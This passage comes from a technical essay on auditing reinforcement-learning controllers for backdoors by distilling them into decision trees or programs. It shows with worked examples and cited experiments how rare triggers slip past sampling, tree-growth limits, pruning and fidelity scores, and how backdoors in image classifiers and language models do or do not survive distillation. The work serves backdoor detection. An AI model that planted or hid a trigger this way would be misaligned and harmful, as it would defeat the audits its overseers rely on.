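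They don't sample the whole state space because random sampling "scales poorly with dimension". With ten values per reading, the tank's four readings have 10,000 combinations and the half-cheetah's 17 have 10¹⁷. They concentrate on the states the network often visits and the areas around them, since these determine how well the surrogate performs the task. This is a good reason if the goal is high return, but not if the goal is to find a backdoor, whose trigger may be far from every cluster center.

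Two other steps affect small regions. A leaf stops growing once its average squared error falls below a threshold, which is 0.05 on three of the tasks. At that threshold, a leaf can stop growing even though the command is off by 1 in nearly 5% of its states, if the formula fits everywhere else. Step 8 helps the inspector because it collects the states with the largest disagreements, but only from the states that the surrogate's own rollouts visit.

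The rules can also expose ordinary flaws in a network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues took a rule, mirrored its conditions, and made the network follow the mirrored rule wherever that rule applied. If the return rose, the network had been acting poorly there. On the swimmer, a simulated jointed robot, this raised the return 61% of the time, by up to 4.2%. The test detects flaws that lower the average return, but a rarely triggered backdoor would hardly affect that average.

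### Programs built from PID controllers

Engineers have long controlled machines with PID controllers, named after their proportional, integral and derivative terms. Let e be the error, meaning the target value minus the current reading. The command is

K_P·e + K_I·(sum of recent errors) + K_D·(change in e since the last step).

The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term removes a persistent offset, and the derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. The three constants K set the strength of each response. Many control engineers can read such a formula at a glance, which makes it a natural building block for a surrogate.

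*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) introduced PIRL, a framework in which the policy is a program in a small language. The user supplies a sketch, a grammar that limits the programs further. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed PID controllers and if-then-else statements. A condition could compare a weighted sum of the latest readings with zero, or join several such comparisons with "and" or "or".

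The search for a program starts by recording a trained network's inputs and actions over one lap. It then lists program templates, shortest first, tunes the numbers in each, and keeps the program whose actions have the smallest total difference from the network's over all recorded inputs. Next it adds data from the program's own run, as in DAgger, and tries variations on the current program. The search ends when the return stops improving.

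The resulting acceleration program used 2 of the 29 available sensors. It set the target engine speed to 0.44 if the car was almost exactly on the track's center line, and to 0.40 otherwise. On an easy track, the programs took 62 seconds per lap, compared with 54 for the network. On a harder track, they took 159 seconds, compared with 110. Without the sketch, or without the added data, the search reached its 12-hour limit without finding a program that could finish a lap.

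The programs steered much more smoothly than the network, with a standard deviation in the steering command of 0.13 on the easy track, compared with 0.60 for the network. They also completed laps on four unfamiliar tracks where the network crashed. Verma and colleagues credit the sketch, which rules out erratic behavior. These differences are advantages in a replacement controller, but they also show that the programs weren't close copies of the network. A sketch that removes the network's erratic steering could also remove a planted action.

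Short programs are also easier to verify. For example, Verma and colleagues proved that their program's acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next if the engine speed has been nearly constant. The proof covers only the program, so the network may violate this bound in states where the two differ.

### Alternating between network and program

A distilled program can perform much worse than its network, and Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, call this the distillation gap. Their method, PROPEL, aims to reduce it. The gradual adjustments that train a network often aren't possible with a program, because its structure changes only in jumps. PROPEL therefore alternates between two steps:

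1. Keep the program π fixed and add a small neural correction f, so that the combined policy is π + λf, where λ is a small constant. Train f to increase the return.
2. Find the program that best imitates the combined policy, and use it as the new π. This step is called projection.

Verma and colleagues also bound how much the average program's cost exceeds the best program's. After T rounds, the gap is at most on the order of σ√(1/T + ε) + β, where ε is the projection error, σ² is the variance of the training signal and β is its bias. The projection errors don't build up from round to round. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which may not hold in real control tasks.

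The table gives median lap times in seconds over 25 training runs. "Crash" means that more than half of the runs produced a policy that couldn't complete a lap.

| Controller | G-Track | Aalborg | Ruudskogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 78.8 | 101.1 | crash |
| Program distilled from the network | 108.3 | 163.3 | crash |
| PROPEL program | 93.7 | 147.3 | 124.6 |
| Tree distilled from the network (VIPER) | 83.6 | 110.6 | crash |
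| PROPEL tree | 78.3 | 109.8 | 118.8 |

PROPEL gives better controllers than plain distillation, but it doesn't produce a description of the original network, because the policy it imitates changes in every round. Its best results also came from runs that started with a simple hand-written PID controller, while runs that started from a trained network failed on several tracks. An operator who wants to inspect a given network needs only to apply the projection step to it once.

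### Programs found by editing or written by language models

*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) uses a more general language, with arithmetic, comparisons, if-statements and a short list of constants. The search tries replacing one part of the current program with each valid expression up to a fixed depth, and keeps the edit that brings the program closest to the policy it is copying. Type checking rules out invalid expressions, such as adding a number to a true-or-false value.

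In the pendulum task, the first policy to be copied was a hand-written program in the same language the search used, so an exact copy was possible. After ten rounds, the search had found an effective program that resembled the original but wasn't the same. The paper suggests this was because some areas of the state space had too few observations. A search can therefore miss the right program even when the language can express it.

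In another experiment the original was a small neural network. Four rounds produced a short program:

torque = sin θ · cos(exp(sign(v − 1 + exp(cos θ)²)))

Here θ is the pendulum's angle and v its angular velocity. The sign function returns 1 or −1 except exactly at the boundary, so the expression after sin θ has only two values elsewhere. The program therefore sets the torque to about −0.91 sin θ on one side of a curved boundary and 0.93 sin θ on the other. By round 56 the search had found a 121-token program that matched the network more closely but earned only slightly more reward. Most readers would choose the shorter program and miss whatever else the longer one had captured.

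Language models can now write the program's structure. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera et al., 2025) uses a 7-billion-parameter model to write controllers in Python. The system replaces every number in the code with an adjustable parameter, tunes these parameters in a simulator, and puts the best programs into the next prompt as examples to improve on. Tuning raised the reward from 159 to 252 on a two-legged running task, and from 34 to 153 on a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. All five published controllers have fewer than 35 lines.

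Like the methods that optimize a tree's return directly, this one never queries an existing network, so it can't reveal a backdoor in one. Scoring its programs on how well they match a network's actions, instead of on reward, would turn it into distillation. The published code shows that even short programs need careful reading. In the controller for catching a ball in a cup, one condition checks whether an absolute value is greater than −12.071, which is always true. The Unitree controller has a branch that shifts the joint targets sharply when a velocity reading falls below −32.662, although the robot walks at about 1.5 metres per second. Nobody planted that branch, and it probably never runs, but it has the same form as a backdoor.

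### Which surrogates can contain the tank's backdoor

For the original open-or-closed valve, the tank network's behavior fits in a short program:

```
if 0.60 ≤ level ≤ 0.65 and 0.30 ≤ inflow ≤ 0.35 and 0.80 ≤ temperature ≤ 0.85:
    close the valve
else if level > 0.5:
    open the valve
else:
    close the valve
```

Suppose the operator instead uses a fixed template that opens the valve if a weighted sum of the readings exceeds a threshold and otherwise closes it, with the fitting procedure free to choose the weights and threshold. When inflow is held at 0.33, temperature at 0.82 and pump power at any fixed value, the network opens the valve at a level of 0.55, closes it at 0.62 and opens it again at 0.70. But a weighted sum moves in only one direction as the level rises, so it can cross the threshold at most once. Every version of the template therefore gets at least one of these three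 states wrong, however many recordings of the trigger it is fitted to. A single PID controller has the same limit when the readings are steady, because its command is then a linear function of the level.

A surrogate also can't reproduce the backdoor if it lacks the reading that triggers it. Without temperature, the surrogate must return the same action at 0.78 and 0.82, while the network opens the valve at one and closes it at the other. The user might leave temperature out because it seems irrelevant to the valve, or an automatic step might remove it, as ORCAID does with readings that barely affect the average error.

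A depth limit can have this effect even when the surrogate uses every reading. The trigger region is a small box in the middle of the ranges of level, inflow and temperature. Enclosing a region on all sides in three dimensions takes at least four flat cuts, and reproducing this box exactly takes six. If each path has at most three oblique tests, every region with its own formula extends to the edge of the range of at least one reading. ORCAID's selected surrogates had a depth limit of two or three on five of the nine tasks.

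Even in more flexible languages, the search may fail to find the backdoor. Local search makes one edit at a time, and the edits in the pendulum experiments were too shallow to add all six comparisons at once. Adding only the two comparisons on level would close the valve throughout the band from 0.60 to 0.65. That improves the match only if the trigger is present in more than half of the recorded states in the band, so the search would normally reject the edit.

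PIRL's racing sketch could express the whole rule, since it allows several comparisons joined by "and". But when two programs had lap times within a second of each other, the procedure chose the one with fewer if-statements. A branch that runs only when a rare trigger appears doesn't affect ordinary lap times, so the procedure would choose a program without it.

An operator can still notice that the language is too limited if the recorded states include the trigger, because the surrogate keeps making errors in the same small region however long the fitting continues. When the trigger is missing from those states, the surrogate can match every recorded action and still lack the backdoor, whatever the language.

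## Why a rare trigger can vanish while fidelity stays high

Suppose the tank network contains the backdoor, and distillation has produced the two-leaf tree that opens the valve whenever the level exceeds 0.5. The tree matches the network everywhere except in the trigger region, where it always disagrees with the network. The backdoor may have disappeared when the operator chose which states to record, when CART grew the tree, or when someone pruned it to make it easier to read. In each case, the usual scores barely change.

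### Fidelity depends on which states it averages over

For a policy with separate actions, such as open and closed, fidelity over a set S of states is

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1{surrogate(s) = network(s)},

where the term after the sum is 1 if the two actions agree in state s and 0 if they differ. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, use this formula to compare game-playing networks with trees and regression models. If the states come from a probe distribution μ, F estimates the probability that surrogate and network agree in a state drawn from μ.

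Dividing the states into regions A₁, A₂, … shows how much each region contributes:

1 − F = μ(A₁)·d₁ + μ(A₂)·d₂ + …

Here μ(Aₖ) is the probability of drawing a state from region Aₖ, and dₖ is the share of that region in which the actions differ. For the two-leaf tree, d is 1 in the trigger region and 0 everywhere else, so the tree's fidelity is 1 minus the probability of the trigger region. That probability depends entirely on μ.

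| Probe distribution | Probability of the trigger region | Tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation that never enters the region | 0 | 100% |
| All readings uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.000125 | 99.9875% |
| Level uniform from 0.5 to 1, other readings from 0 to 1 | 0.00025 | 99.975% |
| Level from 0.60 to 0.65, other readings from 0 to 1 | 0.0025 | 99.75% |
| Level from 0.60 to 0.65, inflow from 0.30 to 0.35, other readings from 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 95% |
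| Trigger region only | 1 | 0% |

All six figures are correct, and they all describe the same tree and the same network.

In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) measured this effect using a small neural network that classified points in a plane. Burger picked 50 points near the network's decision boundary, fitted a simple surrogate around each one, and tested it on 4,500 fresh points scattered around the same spot. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.1094 within 0.3 of the chosen point and 0.0437 beyond 0.7. The overall error was 0.0536, about half the error within 0.3, because only 4.3% of the test points were that close. Burger also scored the surrogates on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than a constant prediction. They scored 0.74 overall but only 0.26 near the chosen points.

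That experiment involved a classifier, and its inner region was large compared with a trigger. Under uniform sampling, the tank's trigger region has about 1/340 the weight of Burger's inner region, so even a complete failure in the trigger region hardly changes the average.

Fidelity can also vary with a single variable. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, compared a network trained on Californian housing data with a linear surrogate. R² was about 0.65 for both the middle 80% and the top tenth of incomes, but only 0.289 for the bottom tenth.

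Engineers face a similar problem when they use a fast surrogate to estimate how often a system fails. In one test in *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026), a surrogate built from 70 random samples was accurate overall but visibly wrong in the regions associated with failure. Its estimate of the failure probability was off by about 3%, and adding a local surrogate cut the error to 0.01%. The paper describes this weakness as a known limitation of global surrogates for rare events. Those engineers can recognize a failure when they see one, which helps them decide where to add samples, whereas someone inspecting a network for a backdoor doesn't know where the trigger is.

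### Sampling the readings uniformly

The simplest way to cover the whole state space is to draw every reading at random between 0 and 1. Each of the three trigger readings then has a 0.05 chance of falling in its range, so a sample hits the trigger region with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125. The chance that n independent samples all miss is

(1 − 0.000125)ⁿ.

For 10,000 samples this is 29%. A 95% chance of at least one hit takes about 24,000 samples.

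One hit is rarely enough, because users often set a minimum leaf size to keep a tree from fitting noise. If a leaf must hold 20 states, collecting that many trigger states takes 20/0.000125 = 160,000 samples on average. Because the number of hits varies, a 95% chance of at least 20 hits requires about 223,000 samples.

A computer can easily query a small policy network that many times, so uniform sampling is practical for the tank. It quickly becomes less practical as the trigger involves more readings. If the trigger confines each of six readings to 5% of its range, a 95% chance of at least one hit requires about 190 million samples, and filling a 20-state leaf requires 1.28 billion on average.

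Testing the finished tree on fresh states has the same weakness. If the tree and the network agree in all 10,000 test states, the operator can be 95% confident only that they disagree in less than about 0.03% of the space. The trigger region is less than half that size, so a tree that lacks the backdoor could still get a perfect test score.

### Recording ordinary operation

Most distillation methods record rollouts instead of sampling uniformly. Suppose the tank's hot liquid arrives only with strong inflow, so that in ordinary operation the temperature never exceeds 0.70 while the inflow is near 0.33. The probability of hitting the trigger region is then 0, so the chance of missing it is 1 for every n, and recording for longer doesn't help. DAgger doesn't help either, because the tree's own rollouts take place in the same tank with the same inflow pattern. Someone with access to the heater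 could still produce the three trigger readings at the same time.

Even if the tank sometimes enters the region during operation, rollouts are also more likely to miss it than the same number of independent samples, because successive states are similar and trigger states therefore come in clusters. Suppose that the tank enters the region once every 160,000 steps on average and stays for 20 steps. The long-run share of trigger states is then 0.000125, the same as under uniform sampling. If the visits are independent, a recording of 160,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no trigger states, compared with about two in a billion for 160,000 independent samples.

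*In Search of Trees* (2024) describes a program that searches for the best small tree by trying different thresholds, and saves computing time by skipping redundant rollouts. In its simplest example, two candidate trees test whether a single reading is at least 1 or at least 2. If the first tree's rollout never visits a state between 1 and 2, the second tree would produce the same rollout, so the program doesn't run it. This shortcut is safe when the goal is to find a good controller. But for the same reason, a rollout that never enters the trigger region can't distinguish a tree with the backdoor from one without it.

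*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which the distilled network played Ms. Pac-Man and took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. A tree with a single leaf matched it perfectly, but the paper notes that this match is trivial and carries no information. The network might act quite differently in other states, and the fidelity score would still be perfect.

### Growing the tree from a few trigger states

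Suppose that sampling has gone well and 160,000 uniform samples include 20 trigger states. CART first splits on level at 0.5. The group above 0.5 has 80,000 states, and the valve is closed in 20 of them, a share of q = 0.00025. With two actions, Gini impurity is 2q(1 − q), or about 0.0005, so this group is already almost pure.

Consider a split that leaves all 20 closed states on one side, and let f be the fraction of the group on that side. The share of closed states there is q/f, and the other side is pure. The average impurity after the split is f · 2(q/f)(1 − q/f) = 2q(1 − q/f), so the reduction is

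2q(1 − q) − 2q(1 − q/f) = 2q²(1/f − 1).

The reduction is larger when f is smaller. Splitting on temperature at 0.80 confines the closed states to 20% of the group, compared with 30% for level at 0.65 and 35% for inflow at 0.35. CART therefore chooses temperature, which reduces impurity by 2 × 0.00025² × 4 = 5 × 10⁻⁷. The split on level at 0.5 reduced impurity by about 0.5, or a million times as much.

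The table follows the branch that contains the trigger states. Each reduction applies to the group that the test divides.

| Test added to the branch | States left | Share closed | Impurity reduction | Action if the branch ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level above 0.5 | 80,000 | 0.025% | 0.5 | open |
| Temperature above 0.80 | 16,000 | 0.125% | 0.0000005 | open |
| Temperature below 0.85 | 4,000 | 0.5% | 0.000009 | open |
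| Level below 0.65 | 1,200 | 1.7% | 0.0001 | open |
| Level above 0.60 | 400 | 5% | 0.001 | open |
| Inflow below 0.35 | 140 | 14% | 0.009 | open |
| Inflow above 0.30 | 20 | 100% | 0.24 | closed |

The first five backdoor tests don't change any action, because most of the states in the branch are still open. A tree that stops after any of them behaves exactly like the two-leaf tree. To reach the last and most valuable test, CART must first add several that seem almost worthless.

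Common limits on tree growth can easily stop it before then:

- **Depth:** the complete branch has seven tests, so a limit of six removes the only one that matters.
- **Minimum improvement:** any required reduction above 5 × 10⁻⁷ rules out the first backdoor test.
- **Minimum leaf size:** if every leaf must hold 50 states, the 20 trigger states share a leaf with at least 30 ordinary ones, and the leaf returns "open". With a minimum of 20, as few as 11 trigger states could produce a "closed" leaf, because they would outnumber nine ordinary neighbors, but the edges of the region would be less accurate.
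- **Number of leaves:** standard software with such a limit makes the splits that reduce impurity most across the whole dataset first. In a real network, many of these refine ordinary boundaries. If the switching level slopes from 0.51 at zero inflow to 0.49 at full inflow, the best first split along this slope, in the group above 0.5, reduces impurity by about 0.003. That is more than 5,000 times the reduction from the first backdoor test.

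Removing all the limits doesn't solve the problem if there are too few trigger states. Suppose that 10,000 samples include just one trigger state, with a level of 0.62 and a temperature of 0.82. CART can isolate it with two temperature tests, one just below 0.82 and one just above. The resulting leaf closes the valve whenever the level exceeds 0.5 and the temperature lies in a band about 0.0002 wide, whatever the inflow. This rule covers only about 0.4% of the trigger region. If the state's pump power is below 0.18 or above 0.82, CART isolates it using pump power instead, which has nothing to do with the backdoor. A reader could reasonably dismiss either rule as noise.

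### Pruning removes what rollouts don't use

Pruning can remove the backdoor even from a tree that has captured it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* tests three pruning methods. The simplest cuts the tree at a chosen depth. Another turns a node into a leaf if its impurity is low enough. In the tank, the node above level 0.5 has an impurity of 0.0005, so any higher threshold deletes the whole backdoor branch. After each cut, a cleanup step merges neighboring leaves that have the same action. This would also erase an unfinished backdoor branch whose leaves all return "open", removing the last sign of unusual behavior near a temperature of 0.80.

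The third and most successful method relies on visit counts:

1. Run the tree and count how often each node is visited.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes and measure the return.
3. Accept the cut if the return is high enough. If it isn't, split the batch in half and try each half separately, down to single nodes if necessary.
4. Clean up the tree, count the visits again and repeat.
5. When no other node can go, retry the ones that failed earlier. Stop when every remaining cut would lower the return too far.

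A cut at step i must leave a return of at least

R_min = min(max(Rᵢ₋₁ − Δ, Φ), Γ),

where Rᵢ₋₁ is the return before the cut, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, Φ is the lowest return allowed overall, and Γ is the original tree's return minus Δ. Suppose the original return is 100, Δ is 5 and Φ is 80. The first cut must leave at least 95. If it leaves 96, the next must leave at least 91, and the return can sink in this way to 80. The cap Γ keeps the requirement from rising above 95 if an early cut happens to improve the return.

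If no rollout enters the trigger region, the backdoor leaf has zero visits and is among the first candidates for removal. Removing it doesn't change any action in the rollouts, so the return changes only through random variation. If the cut fails because another node in the batch was important, halving the batch soon separates that node from the backdoor leaf. The procedure will therefore almost certainly delete the backdoor.

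The paper notes that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so it checks the return after every cut. This check protects a node that handles an occasional emergency during the test rollouts, but not one that acts only when somebody sets off the trigger. Someone inspecting the network could use the same visit counts to find the unvisited leaves and read those first.

### What VIPER's weights do to trigger states

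VIPER's weights can make recorded trigger states more prominent, because they favor states where a wrong action would greatly reduce reward, and a planted action may do so. Suppose that 40,000 recorded states include five from the trigger region, each with 80 times the weight of an ordinary state. A resampled training set of the same size then contains about 400 copies of them. The first backdoor split now reduces impurity thousands of times more than before, and the copies count toward the minimum leaf size. However, the copies add no information about where the trigger region ends, because they still represent only five different states.

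Weighting the dataset can't add a trigger state that nobody recorded. Bastani and colleagues sample each state in the dataset with probability proportional to its weight, and give all other states zero probability.

The weights can even remove trigger states from the training data. Each state's weight is V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a), where V(s) is the Q-value of the network's own action. If that action is the worst one, the two terms are equal and the weight is 0. The tank has only two actions, and in the trigger region the network takes the worse one. With exact values, VIPER would never draw those states for training, even if the dataset contained thousands of them. The formula works as intended only if the network usually acts well.

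In practice, the outcome depends on where Q comes from. If a network chooses the action with the highest estimated Q-value, the backdoor works only if the planted action has the highest estimate in the trigger region, so the weight there is positive even though the action is harmful. With the log-probability substitute used for PPO, trigger states get a large weight when the backdoored network is very confident in its planted action. An operator inspecting a network with VIPER should therefore check which version of Q the software uses.

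Weighting can reach unsampled states if a complete list of states exists. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) adapts an older method that weights each state by how often it appears in simulations. The older method gives a state that never appears a weight of 0, which can amount to deleting it. The new version gives it a weight of 10⁻⁶ instead, which is possible because it starts from a mathematical model that lists every state. An operator whose sensors give continuous readings has no such list. So small a weight would also make an already tiny reduction in impurity even smaller.

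### Why return guarantees leave unvisited states out

An equation in Bastani and colleagues' proof shows exactly which states affect the return. Write J for expected cost, as before. Then

J(surrogate) − J(network) = Σₜ E[V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, surrogate's action)],

where the sum runs over the time steps and each average E is over the states the surrogate visits at that step. A state with no chance of being visited adds nothing to the sum, whatever the surrogate does there.

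A similar argument applies to states that are merely rare. If two policies differ only in one region, their average returns differ by at most the probability that a rollout enters that region times the largest possible difference in return. If one rollout in a million meets the trigger, and the planted action can lower the return by at most 500 points, the averages differ by at most 0.0005, which is too small for any realistic number of test runs to detect.

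Mazoure, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of Reinforcement Learning Policies in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, give a return guarantee for a policy that doesn't even try to copy the original in unvisited states. They divide the readings and actions into bins and record N rollouts. The new policy copies the recorded action frequencies in the states the original visited, and picks actions at random in all the others. With probability 1 − 2δ, its return differs from the original's by at most

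(2r/(1 − γ)) · √((3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ)) / 2N),

where r is the largest reward, γ is the discount factor, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of state and action bins. The bound has no term for the quality of the random actions. It is also very loose. With ten bins per reading, the tank has 10,000 states and two actions. For γ = 0.99, it takes about 12 million rollouts to bring the bound down to a tenth of the highest possible return. Even then, the policy it covers could be opening and closing the valve at random in the trigger region.

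Kinská and colleagues provide a much tighter guarantee, but their trees still leave out most states. Their tool starts from a complete model of a system rather than a neural network to distill. It computes an optimal controller and builds a small tree whose probability of success from the starting state is within ε of the best possible. For tasks with rewards, the guarantee applies to the expected reward. A model checker, a program that calculates such values exactly or to a set precision, confirms the result.

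The tool shrinks its trees by removing states that don't affect this value, such as those the controller can't reach from the start. It can also drop states where even the worst choices would lower the probability of success by less than ε. In one example, a robot must cross a hillside grid to a repair site without hitting obstacles, and it slips south 10% of the time. An exact tree for the optimal controller has 33 nodes. Removing irrelevant states, along with similar steps, cut it to 21 nodes without any loss, and allowing ε = 0.001 cut it to five. The five-node tree sends the robot up to the top edge, right to the far side, and then down.

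With ε = 0.01, the tool needed only a single node for nearly half of 38 benchmark problems, because taking the same action in every state came within 0.01 of the optimum. Such a tree summarizes what the task requires very well, but it gives almost no information about what a particular controller does in unusual states.

### Return and fidelity in published results

Many distillation papers judge a surrogate mainly by its return. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, the tree and the network both earned 355 on the swimmer task and 94 on a version of mountain car with continuous actions. Equal returns don't show that the tree and the network take the same actions. On the moon-landing task, the tree earned more than the network. The paper suggests that the network may have been overfitted and that the simpler tree generalized better.

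Choosing between surrogates by return also makes a backdoor harder to find. DAgger and VIPER produce several trees and keep the one that does best in validation. If the validation rollouts never include the trigger, a tree with the backdoor and an otherwise identical tree without it earn the same return. If the rollouts include the trigger, the tree with the backdoor usually earns less, so the selection tends to discard it even though it is the more accurate copy of the policy.

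The two papers that report both fidelity and return found that one poorly predicts the other. Qian and Zhao fitted their surrogates to a small number of states near the boundaries between actions, 36 for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for RoadRunner. A logistic regression agreed with one Ms. Pac-Man network in 82.9% of states but played noticeably worse than the network. A tree agreed with one RoadRunner network in only 54.7% of states but played slightly better than the network.

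Qian and colleagues used all the states the network visited. On the moon-landing task, a tree agreed with one network in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of the network's return. A logistic regression agreed in only 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the network's return. They concluded that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one, but for inspection, fidelity matters more.

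Even the highest of these scores is far too coarse to reveal a small backdoor. At 82.9% fidelity, the surrogate and the network disagree in about 17% of the tested states, while the tank's backdoor would change a fidelity score by only about a hundredth of a percentage point under uniform sampling.

The gap between fidelity and performance also appears outside control. In another test, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate matched the network closely, with an R² of 0.92, but predicted the actual costs with an R² of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogate missed only a small part of the network's behavior, but that part included everything that made the network better than a linear model.

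Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, criticize existing methods, including VIPER, for pursuing reward at the expense of agreement. On one task in the strategy game StarCraft II, they report that VIPER's rules explained the network's actions only about 40% of the time. Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the surrogate's action probabilities differ from the network's:

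reward = U(s) − η(π(a|s) − π̃(a|s))²,

where U is the discounted return, π the network, π̃ the surrogate, and η the strength of the penalty. In their experiments this improved both agreement and performance. For inspection it is a better objective than return alone, but it applies the penalty only in states that rollouts visit. A surrogate that ignores a trigger outside those states pays no penalty for it.

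## What experiments show about backdoors after distillation

The most direct measurements of how distillation affects backdoors come from image classifiers, not controllers. Researchers call the original network the teacher and the copy the student. The student is usually another neural network, not a tree or a program. Researchers measure attack success, the share of images containing the trigger that a model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

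### Four backdoors that disappeared

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, planted backdoors in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Four of the backdoors came from earlier papers, and their triggers are a small patch, a faint overlay, an added reflection and a slight warping of the picture. They then distilled each backdoored classifier, the teacher, into a smaller student, using only unmodified photographs. Training gave a weight of 0.7 to matching the teacher's class probabilities and the rest to matching the correct labels.

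They did this for two pairs of networks. In the first, the teacher was a ResNet50 and the student was a ResNet18, a smaller network of the same family. In the second, the teacher was a ResNet18 and the student was a ResNet18 with half as many channels. The table gives attack success in percent.

| Backdoor | ResNet50 teacher | ResNet18 student | ResNet18 teacher | Half-width student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
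| BadNets (patch) | 99.11 | 0.11 | 99.00 | 0.12 |
| Blend (overlay) | 99.89 | 0.10 | 99.64 | 0.12 |
| Refool (reflection) | 97.73 | 0.80 | 96.37 | 0.98 |
| WaNet (warping) | 99.98 | 0.09 | 98.25 | 0.58 |
| Persistent backdoor, first version | 99.95 | 96.23 | 99.93 | 94.83 |
| Persistent backdoor, second version | 100.00 | 96.65 | 100.00 | 98.96 |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would pick the attacker's class 0.1% of the time, so several of the students in the first four rows are at chance level. The missing backdoor does not show up in accuracy on clean images, which was between 70.4% and 71.0% for the ResNet18 students of these four teachers and 70.5% for the student of a clean teacher.

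To find the cause, Lee and colleagues also identified the channels inside the networks that contributed most to the planted answer and measured how much they contributed on 20,000 clean images. For the four conventional backdoors, these channels ranked at about the 20th percentile or lower. Clean images barely activate the part of the teacher that contains the backdoor, so the student has almost none of the backdoor's behavior to copy.

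Triggers that lie within the ordinary data are the exception, as the last two rows of the table show. They survive because distillation trains the student on the teacher's response to them.

Even these backdoors depended on the choice of distillation data. In a control experiment, Lee and colleagues distilled the same teachers on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. When the subset included the attacker's target class, attack success in the students was 94.68% and 99.96% for the two versions. When it didn't, attack success was 0% for both, and accuracy was slightly higher. Lee and colleagues conclude that the subset without the target class lacked the examples that transfer the backdoor. Another possible explanation is that a student that never sees an image of a class may never learn to predict that class. Similarly, in the tank example, if the recordings include no state with a closed valve,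 the tree has a single leaf that outputs "open", and it lacks both the backdoor and half of the normal rule.

A backdoor can survive distillation even when the student's accuracy is poor. Students distilled on computer-generated images classified only about 15% of clean images correctly, but attacks using the persistent backdoors succeeded 95% to 100% of the time.

### Distillation as a cleansing defense

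Defenders have deliberately used this loss for years. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) considered a user who has downloaded a suspicious classifier and has some clean, unlabeled images. Their method copies the network, resets some of the copy's weights to random values, and trains the copy to match the original's output probabilities on 5,000 clean images. They reset a larger share of the weights in the deeper layers, where they found that resetting weakens the backdoor without destroying much useful knowledge.

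The method cut the success rates of four backdoor attacks from 91–100% to 2–5%, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Ordinary retraining on labeled images left one of the four attacks with a 97% success rate. Resetting the weights probably accounts for some of the improvement, so these results isolate the effect of distillation less clearly than those in Lee and colleagues' table.

Later work showed that distillation does not always remove backdoors. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested two backdoors known to survive distillation. They used a form of distillation in which the student learns to match the teacher's internal features as well as its answers. On a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, attack success rates in the students were still between 73% and 96%. Adding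 a step that suppresses unusual variation in the teacher's features before the student copies them reduced attack success to less than 14%, but also lowered the students' accuracy by a few points.

Both papers aim to produce a safe replacement for the network. If an operator plans to run the surrogate instead of the network, losing the backdoor is a benefit. An auditor, however, needs the surrogate to describe a network that will stay in service. If distillation has removed the backdoor, the auditor finds nothing wrong in the surrogate's rules and approves a network that still contains the backdoor. The better distillation works as a defense, the more misleading it is as an inspection, although the cleansed surrogate can still serve as a reference to compare the network with.

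### What makes a copy keep more of the backdoor

Whether a backdoor carries over to the student depends partly on how heavily the student relies on the teacher. *BackWeak* (2025) presents a backdoor for image classifiers and varies how much weight the student's training gives to the teacher's outputs rather than the correct labels. Raising this weight from 0.1 to 0.9 raised attack success in the student from 18.51% to 99.49%. Lee and colleagues saw the same effect with the first version of their persistent backdoor, where reducing the weight from 0.7 to 0.5 cut attack success in the half-width student from 95% to 53%.

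This helps inspection because a tree grown with DAgger or VIPER learns only from the network's actions, without a separate set of correct actions that would push it toward normal behavior. If the recorded states include the trigger, the training data labels those states with the planted action.

The amount of information the student gets from each of the teacher's answers also matters. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) studied language models trained to refuse any request containing a trigger. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests. Students that learned from the teachers' written output refused 1.72% on average, slightly less than models that had not been distilled (2.19%). Students that learned to match the teachers' probabilities for each next word refused 20.47% on average, and up to 85.5% in one case, though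 their training data included no examples of the planted refusal. Most of these figures come from a single training run. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) similarly reports that existing language-model backdoors don't reliably pass through distillation, but that some can, with attack success rates of up to about 60% in the student.

CART records only the network's chosen action for each state. Like a language model's written output, this leaves out how close the network came to choosing something else. Surrogates fitted to Q-values or action probabilities, such as linear model U-trees, receive more of this information, but I don't expect them to gain as much from it as the language models did. Each training example changes weights that a neural student uses for all inputs, so a faint signal in ordinary examples can alter its response to a trigger it has never seen. In a tree, by contrast,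 each leaf depends only on the recorded states that fall into it.

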